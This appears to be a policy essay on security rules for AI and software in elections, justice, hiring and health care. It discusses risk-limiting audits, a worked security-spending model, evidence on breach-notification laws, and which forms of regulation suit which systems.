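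The AI Act's category for elections is narrow. It covers systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote, but excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. A tool that cleans the voter roll or checks signatures is intended to administer the election, so it probably isn't in this category, although a break-in to such a tool could stop people from voting. The Act's biometrics category doesn't clearly cover these tools either, because it excludes systems that only verify that a person is who they claim to be. An official chatbot that gives polling dates is probably also outside the elections category, since its purpose is to inform voters.

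### Software independence

Software independence, a safeguard for vote counting, is stronger than any of these rules. A voting system is software-independent if an undetected fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. The software may be wrong, or an attacker may have replaced it, but there must be a way to discover if it produced the wrong winner.

Paper ballots that voters mark themselves are the usual way to achieve this. The voter creates the record before any counting software reads it, so the software can miscount the ballot but not change it. Paperless touchscreen machines don't achieve this, because their only record of the vote is what the software stored. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) consider machine-printed receipts inferior to hand-marked ballots, since voters may not check the receipts.

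The paper is useful only if somebody looks at it. A risk-limiting audit is a way to look at just enough of it. In the most efficient kind, a comparison audit, it goes like this:

1. Officials list where every ballot is stored and export how the voting system read each one.
2. They draw ballots at random.
3. People read each drawn ballot and compare it with the system's reading.
4. They stop once the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. Otherwise they continue, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand. The hand count then replaces the reported result.

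The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit stops too early when the reported winner actually lost. With a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. The share of all elections that end with the wrong winner should be below 10%, because most reported outcomes are right and the audit cannot overturn a right one.

For a 10% limit, Lindeman and Stark give a stopping rule that needs only a pencil. After n ballots, the audit can stop if

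n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4 × (o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) / m

Here m is the diluted margin, which is the smallest gap in votes between the winner and a loser, divided by the number of ballots cast. The terms o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of ballots on which the system overstated the winner's lead by one and two votes, respectively, and u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of those on which it understated the lead by the same amounts. In a contest with 10,000 ballots, where the winner has 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500, m is 5%. If the audit finds no errors, it can stop after 4.8/0.05 = 96 ballots. At a diluted margin of 2%, it needs 240.

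The 4.8 comes from a simple question about luck. Suppose 100,000 people voted and the reported margin is 2,000 votes, or 2%. Giving one loser's vote to the winner changes the margin by two, so software that produced a false winner must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1%. The chance that 240 random ballots include none of them is

0.99^240 ≈ 0.09

which is just under 10%. The bare minimum would be about 4.6 divided by the margin, and the slightly larger number leaves room for occasional errors. The sample hardly depends on the size of the electorate, so 240 ballots would also be enough for ten million voters.

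Errors make the audit longer. At a 2% margin, auditors check 70 more ballots for each ballot on which the system missed a faint mark for a loser. They check 350 more for each one on which it gave a loser's vote to the winner, because a working machine should almost never do this.

If a voting system can't export its reading of each ballot, auditors can use ballot polling, which checks only whether the winner leads in a random sample. Ballot polling needs far more ballots in close races. When the winner has 52% of the vote, Lindeman and Stark expect it to need 3,860 ballots on average. In a two-candidate race with no blank ballots, comparing sampled ballots with the system's readings would need only 120. Checking whole batches requires even more ballots than polling. Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method would have needed about 1,300 ballot cards for Georgia's 2022 audit, which tabulated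 more than 231,000.

Federal guidelines for voting machines include the principle of software independence, but states choose whether to make the guidelines mandatory. State laws on audits also vary. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit might be "mere theater" if officials can't show that nobody altered, added or lost any ballots.

### What a ballot audit can't find

These audits check the count, but most election AI is used at an earlier stage. Suppose again that 100,000 people vote and candidate A really leads by 2,000 votes. An intruder alters the signature-matching software so that officials wrongly reject 3,000 postal ballots from areas where A has 85% of the vote and B has 15%. A loses 2,550 votes and B loses 450, which cuts A's lead by 2,100 and makes B the winner by 100 votes.

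An audit of the remaining 97,000 ballots would probably confirm B's victory, since every ballot in the boxes matches the count. The audit wouldn't include the rejected ballots, which are still in their envelopes, so people would have to catch the attack at the signature stage. Many states let voters correct a rejected signature, and in California two officials must agree before rejecting a ballot. An extra 3,000 rejections from a few areas would also look suspicious. But these safeguards depend on officials checking the software's judgement themselves, even when they have thousands of envelopes to get through.

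### Where is the paper ballot for a sentence or a job application?

| Field | What the AI relies on | What a break-in could do | Main security rules in December 2026 | What could reveal a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Criminal-history databases, filing systems, evidence stores | Expose an informant or raise a defendant's risk score | CJIS policy for FBI data, the federal judiciary's own framework, and data protection law in the EU | Original records and recordings, if the defence can see them |
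| Hiring | Vendors' applicant databases and employers' logins | Expose applicants or reject somebody for no reason | General data-security laws in the US, and the GDPR in the EU | The application as the applicant sent it, if anyone compares it |
| Elections | Voter rolls, stored signatures, websites | Remove a voter, reject a ballot or give a false polling date | Adequate security for US voter rolls, and voluntary guidelines for voting machines | Paper ballots for the count, and voters' own complaints for the rest |

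A ballot audit works because the voter made a record that the software couldn't change, and people can usually agree on how to read it. Criminal justice has some records like this. A court can check a missed hearing against the original file and recalculate a simple risk score by hand, and a defendant can contest the score and appeal. These safeguards fail if the vendor keeps the formula secret or the database holds the only copy of the record. A check can show that a score was correctly calculated from true inputs, but not that it was fair, because there is no agreed right answer to how dangerous somebody is.

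Hiring has fewer checks against tampering. Applicants know what they submitted but usually don't see what the employer's system stored, and they may get a rejection without a reason. An employer could keep a separate copy of each application and run a random sample through an untouched copy of the model. A large difference in scores would suggest tampering. The hiring laws of New York City and Illinois don't require this check, and applicants, who have the strongest reason to want it, can't run it themselves.

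Sampling would also protect a defendant or a job applicant less than it protects a candidate in an election. Election officials can ignore a few misread ballots if the winner's lead is large enough. Suppose, though, that an intruder has altered 100 of 10,000 risk scores. Checking 230 random cases gives a 90% chance of finding at least one altered score. A court that finds one has to check the remaining 9,770 cases too, because an altered score in any of them could be keeping somebody in jail.

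## Should critical uses face stricter security rules?

The main argument for stricter rules in health care, justice, hiring and elections is that the people who may suffer most of the harm if attackers break in have no say in how much the company spends on security. For example, people do not choose the company that stores a county's risk scores when they are defendants, or the vendor that sorts a hospital's scans when they are patients.

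Some of the harm is also permanent. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can make a leaked diagnosis secret again or give back the two months a defendant spent in jail. Compensation is therefore a much worse substitute for prevention in critical uses than in online shopping.

The hospital does choose its vendor, but it can't easily judge the vendor's security. Gandal, Moore and colleagues point out in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that firms struggle to tell whether even the protection they buy for themselves works. Suppose two vendors offer equally accurate scan services, but one spends $400,000 a year more on security and so has to charge more. A hospital that can't see the difference in security will probably buy the cheaper service. A binding minimum would stop the careless vendor from undercutting the careful one.

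Courts and elections also depend on public trust. An intruder who reads a voter database and changes nothing can still give the losing side a reason to reject the result. Security rules can require logs and separate backups, which would help officials show that nobody altered the records, although the rules can't settle such a dispute alone.

Some duties have wide support. In a consultation in early 2025, the British government asked whether every organisation and individual should have to report ransomware attacks, with a first report within 72 hours. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents agreed. The respondents were not a random sample, though, and reporting an attack costs much less than preventing one.

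### Do customers punish companies for poor security?

Rules would matter less if companies lost business after a break-in. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tests whether this happened to Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores. In 2014 thieves got into its network with a vendor's stolen login and took 56 million card numbers.

The researchers used one bank's debit card payments over 20 weeks to compare 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 stores that were farther away. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business. The researchers found no evidence that they did. The estimate for sales is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15%, but the estimate for visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

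Investors don't seem to punish companies much either. An earlier study found that share prices fell 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and the effect was short-lived. Home Depot's customers could at least have shopped at Lowe's instead, but a patient with a suspected brain bleed can't compare hospitals' software suppliers before seeking treatment.

### How much should a vendor spend?

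Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model of security spending shows how large the resulting gap can be. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), which explains the model, starts from the problem that an organisation must decide how much of its limited money to spend on security. Frailey (2024), in *The Effects of Privacy Regulation on the Supply of Stolen Data*, uses a simple version in which each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before and the risk never reaches zero.

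Suppose the scan vendor spends z dollars a year, and its yearly chance of a serious break-in is

0.2 / (1 + z/100,000)

With no security spending, the chance of a break-in is 20% a year. If a break-in would cost the vendor $2 million, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance and saves the vendor an average of $200,000 a year. A second $100,000 would reduce the chance only from 10% to 6.7%. That would save about $67,000, which is less than it costs, and the vendor does best by spending exactly $100,000.

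Now suppose the break-in would also cost patients and hospitals $16 million. In general, if the total loss is L dollars and L is at least 500,000, the best amount to spend is

z = 100,000 × (√(L/500,000) − 1)

For a loss of $18 million, this gives $500,000.

| | What the vendor would choose | What is best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss taken into account | $2 million | $18 million |
| Spending per year | $100,000 | $500,000 |
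| Chance of a break-in | 10% | 3.3% |
| Average yearly loss to the vendor | $200,000 | $67,000 |
| Average yearly loss to others | $1,600,000 | $533,000 |
| Total, including spending | $1,900,000 | $1,100,000 |

The higher spending saves $800,000 a year overall, but it leaves the vendor about $267,000 worse off. A well-run company with good information would still choose the lower amount, so advice and training alone would not raise spending to the higher amount.

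Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two families of formulas they studied, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the average loss without any protection. The vendor's own average loss would be $400,000, so its limit is about $147,000. For everyone together, the average loss would be $3.6 million and the limit about $1.3 million. A vendor that cites the 37% limit to argue against a $500,000 requirement is therefore counting only its own losses.

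The limit depends on the formula. If the only useful measure were a $300,000 network rebuild that removed the risk, the vendor should pay for it, although that is 75% of its average loss. The model also covers only one company and one period, assumes that the company knows the risks and cares only about averages, and leaves out attackers' reactions. One vendor's better protection may only send attackers to an easier target, in which case the benefit to society is smaller than the table suggests. The benefit is larger if the protection stops malicious code from spreading to the vendor's customers.

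A central question is therefore how much of the loss falls on others. Thomas Lenard and Paul Rubin argued in 2005 and 2006 that laws on disclosing breaches were unnecessary, partly because businesses already paid around 90% of the cost of identity theft. But many of those businesses were banks and shops that may not have lost the data themselves. In the example above, the vendor bears only 11% of the loss.

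### The case against stricter rules

A system can comply with security rules and still be insecure. Paradox.ai passed its ISO 27001 audit while an administrator's account had the password "123456". Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators that found ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security. Stricter rules might also require a vendor's only security engineer to spend time on compliance documents instead of on securing the inference server.

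Duties also overlap. A bank's AI supplier may have to deal with the AI Act, the GDPR and contract terms the bank needs to comply with DORA. Teichmann (2026) wants regulators to coordinate the AI Act with NIS2 and DORA because a cyberattack can make an AI system's other risks worse (*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*). In the United States, a company that loses customers' data may have to follow up to 51 different notification laws. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) note that both consumer groups and companies have favoured a single federal law (*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*). Companies objected at least partly to the inconsistency, which a stricter but uniform law could reduce.

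Small companies have the most to lose from stricter rules because much of the cost is fixed. A $50,000 audit takes 5% of revenue at a company with $1 million in sales, but 0.05% at one with $100 million. New York's financial regulator tightened its security rules in stages up to 2025. *New York's Latest Cyber Rules Pressure Small Companies, Vendors* (Dissent, 2025) reproduces a report by Cassandre Coyer that the changes might most affect smaller companies and vendors that the rules don't formally cover. Those vendors are affected because regulated companies pass the requirements on to their suppliers. Supporters of the rules could call this a success, since break-ins often happen at a supplier like the scan vendor.

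If small vendors leave the market, their customers may move to a few large clouds. In the earlier example of 50 hospitals with unrelated suppliers, about four had a break-in in a typical year. If all 50 moved to one large company with a 2% yearly chance of a break-in, the average would fall to one hospital a year, but a break-in would affect all 50 at once. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse one national failure is than 50 separate local ones.

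Finally, a rule can delay a useful system. Suppose a scan service would save ten patients a year, but an insecure version has a 10% yearly chance of a break-in that harms 20. A rule cuts this chance to 3% but delays the service by six months. The service would help a net eight patients a year without the rule and 9.4 with it. Because of the delay, the rule would take about three years and four months from the original launch date to produce a net benefit. If the service would save only three patients a year, this would take less than a year. Delay is therefore a stronger reason to exempt a very effective tool than a marginal one.

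These arguments shaped the debate over the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Parliament said the Omnibus was meant to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Haynes, writing in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, attributes it to growing political argument over how to balance innovation and competitiveness with public protection.

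The postponement did not satisfy everyone who wanted lighter rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes, which are mostly cosmetic, only bought the EU time. People who want stricter rules object that the delay leaves patients and job applicants without the Act's security requirements for longer, while doing little about what those requirements will eventually cost.

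### Do security measures and security rules work?

Studies of companies often find that those with more protection report more attacks, because many buy protection only after a breach. Gandal and colleagues tried to correct for this using an official Israeli survey from 2020–21. They studied 993 firms that knew about government security guidance from 2017, and used whether a firm said it had fully followed that guidance to separate precautions taken before an attack from those taken in response to one.

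By one estimate, adopting six basic measures cuts the yearly chance of having to handle an attack from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk. The measures are strong passwords, prompt updates, a second login step, malware detection, software its maker still supports, and encryption.

That effect is very large and may be an overestimate. Firms that followed the guidance had an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 measures, compared with 14.7 for the others, and 42% of them had to handle an attack, compared with 49%. The method largely attributes this seven-point difference to about one additional measure. If the firms that followed the guidance also had better-trained staff, for example, the method overstates the effect of the measures. The survey also left out health, education and finance, and counted attempted attacks as well as successful ones.

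Security measures can work even if rules don't make companies adopt them. *What Work?* (Grindal, 2021) examined four American interventions: a Massachusetts data security law, the HITECH Act for health records, federal action against the hotel chain Wyndham, and New York's security rules for financial firms. For each, Grindal checked whether the number of reported breaches changed after it took effect, allowing for changes in reporting requirements.

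Three of the four sets of rules had no visible effect. New York's were followed by about 27 fewer breaches in the next year. If none of the four had worked and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false positive, there would still have been about a 19% chance that at least one appeared to work. The New York result is encouraging, but other states would need to repeat it before anyone could rely on it.

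Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have a fixed set of basic protections. In a speech for its tenth anniversary, the UK government said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Careful organisations are more likely to seek a certificate, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference. The scheme is better evidence that voluntary rules can have low uptake. The Record reports that just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations, about 0.6%, held a certificate.

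### Does it help to make companies admit breaches?

Researchers have studied laws that require companies to tell people about stolen data far more, because American states adopted them in different years between 2003 and 2018. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared states before and after adoption from 2002 to 2009, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%.

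Vaaler and Greenwood found a similar early effect on identity theft, but it disappeared when they extended the period to 2019. They found no fall in the number of breaches or records lost. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, also used the different adoption dates but found that breaches became significantly less common. They also found that companies under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to repair weaknesses in their internal controls.

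Romanosky and colleagues avoided breach counts because the laws change how many breaches companies report. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and companies disclose 40. A law then reduces the true number to 80 but makes companies disclose 60% of them. The count rises from 40 to 48, although the law has worked. Increased reporting could explain why Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall, but it makes the decrease that Kim and colleagues found harder to dismiss.

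The details of a data breach notification law seem to matter more than whether a state has one. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar identity theft rates before the law changed. The basic duty to notify people and the right to sue each reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%. Requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced them by about 10%, as did applying the law to encrypted data.

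Requiring companies to disclose even breaches with a low risk of harm increased reports of identity theft by about 5%. People who get too many notification letters may start to ignore them, as the legal scholar Fred Cate warned in 2005. Some of the increase may also come from people who notice or report more identity theft because a letter prompted them to look for it.

Frailey compared stolen data for sale online between 2017 and 2023 from countries covered by the GDPR and from other countries. The GDPR requires security as well as notification. After it took effect, the number of stolen data sets from covered countries fell by about 60%, but the total number of records did not fall detectably because the remaining data sets were nearly 70% larger. Taken at face value, these figures imply about a third fewer records, so the total may have fallen by too little for the study to detect.

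Frailey's explanation is that the law made small targets unprofitable, so thieves concentrated on larger ones. If the same holds for AI, gateways and large hosting companies would become more attractive to attackers as small vendors improve their security.

None of these studies examined AI systems, and nearly all measured theft or attacks in general, so they provide little evidence on whether any rule would stop an intruder from altering scan results. They best support the modest conclusion that basic measures help and that reports help more when they go to somebody who can act on them.

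### What form should a rule take?

Lawmakers can tell the vendor what to do, test what it has achieved, or make it pay when something goes wrong.

| Form of rule | What it could require | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controls | A login on every inference server, and critical updates within days | Easy to understand and check | Goes out of date, and may not fit every system |
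| Outcome tests | Hired testers must fail to reach patients' scans | Finds mistakes that no list includes | Expensive, and shows only what the testers tried |
| Audits | An outsider reviews the vendor's controls every year | The hospital need not rely on the vendor's word | The auditor may check documents or the wrong servers |
| Incident reporting | The vendor tells a regulator about break-ins | Helps others defend themselves | Comes too late for the first victims |
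| Liability | The vendor pays for the harm a break-in causes | The vendor can choose the cheapest effective protection | Victims must prove the cause, and the vendor may be unable to pay |
| Duties on cloud providers | Secure defaults and a second login step for all customers | One change protects many small vendors | Does not cover customers' own mistakes |

New York's financial rules are closest to the first form. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2023) considers them more prescriptive than HIPAA and notes that the regulator gave small businesses longer to comply with some requirements. The other three interventions left companies more choice, but they also differed from New York's rules in their penalties and in whom they covered, so the level of detail may not explain Grindal's result.

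Outcome tests suit systems where a failure would be very serious. *Uncertainty in security* (2025) describes how European law now requires some organisations to hire testers who imitate real attackers. Such a test could have found the flaw in NEAR AI's proxy, which would not have appeared on any list of controls. A small vendor, however, should first require a login and install updates promptly, since it would otherwise be paying testers to report obvious problems.

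In the Gordon–Loeb model, liability works well when the vendor can pay for the full loss. If it had to pay the full $18 million, it would choose to spend $500,000 on security without anyone telling it how. If it would go bankrupt after paying $5 million, it has no reason to consider any loss above that, and the formula gives spending of about $216,000 and a break-in chance of 6.3%. Compulsory insurance could close much of this gap if insurers charged careless vendors more, but it would not help a patient who never learns that somebody altered a result. Kesari found that the right to sue had a small effect, which suggests that such problems are serious in practice.

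The value of incident reporting depends on how the law defines an incident. Ali and Hicks asked British regulators how many cyber incidents operators of essential services and some digital companies had reported in 2024, and the answers added up to 30. Britain's NCSC handled 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024. Its figure also covers organisations with no duty to report, so the gap does not measure how many operators broke the law. Part of the gap probably arises because the law concerns incidents that disrupt a service, which quietly copying data usually doesn't do.

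Regulators learned less than they could have from the reports they did receive. All five attacks that English health organisations had to report were ransomware, but the health department had no record of how the attackers got in. When a report includes this detail, such as a stolen key or a flaw in a particular program, other hospitals can check for the same weakness the same day.

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two privacy scholars whom Kesari cites, think data security law fails because it concentrates on the organisations that attackers break into and neglects the companies that make vulnerable software and devices. For AI, this is a good argument for rules on default settings. If an inference server lets strangers use it without a login by default, a single change to it would protect every hobbyist and hospital that installs it. Much of this software is free, though, and its volunteer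 maintainers could abandon it if they were given a legal duty, which large cloud companies are better able to meet.

The forms work best in combination. A reasonable arrangement would require the scan vendor to apply a short list of fixed controls, undergo an independent test before launch and after major changes, and report break-ins to a regulator. Its cloud provider would have to supply secure defaults, and liability would cover harm that the rule-makers failed to anticipate.

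### Should the sector or the consequence set the level?

The EU AI Act mostly sorts systems by product or use, so a vendor can find out early, and fairly cheaply, whether the strict rules apply. But a sector is a crude guide to danger. A hospital may use one program to sort brain scans and another to remind patients about appointments, and the first clearly needs more protection. A research server outside any regulated category may also hold the images that train the hospital's next model.

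The Gordon–Loeb example shows what a uniform level would cost. Using the same risk formula, the best spending depends on the total harm that a break-in could do:

| Total harm from a break-in | Best yearly spending | Remaining chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0 | 20% |
| $2 million | $100,000 | 10% |
| $18 million | $500,000 | 3.3% |
| $50 million | $900,000 | 2% |

Requiring every health care vendor to spend $500,000 on security would waste nearly all of that money on a system that could do little harm and still underprotect one that could do great harm. Every real system needs some security, and a login costs almost nothing. This supports requiring a cheap minimum everywhere and reserving the expensive requirements for systems that could do great harm.

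Teichmann proposes adjusting the AI Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of the harm, and links them to the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" means twice as much, the vendor in the $18 million example would have to spend about $750,000 instead of $500,000. The extra spending makes sense when the estimate of harm is uncertain, or when the harm is hard to value in money, such as a death or a wrongful detention.

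Some rules already depend on how much harm an incident causes. Ali and Hicks report that English health organisations have to notify the government if an incident causes any additional deaths or casualties, or puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. Basing security requirements on harm is harder because somebody has to predict the harm before an incident, and a vendor assessing its own product has a reason to underestimate it. The prediction can also go out of date. A drafting assistant that only writes text becomes far more dangerous once the hospital lets it order examinations, although neither the sector nor the model has changed.

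The best compromise is probably for the regulator to decide who must carry out an assessment based on their sector, and to set how strict the requirements are based on the consequences of a break-in. The regulator could ask how many people one break-in would affect, whether the harm would be reversible, and how long the organisation could work without the system. It should also count all of a vendor's customers together, since they may depend on the same cloud account.
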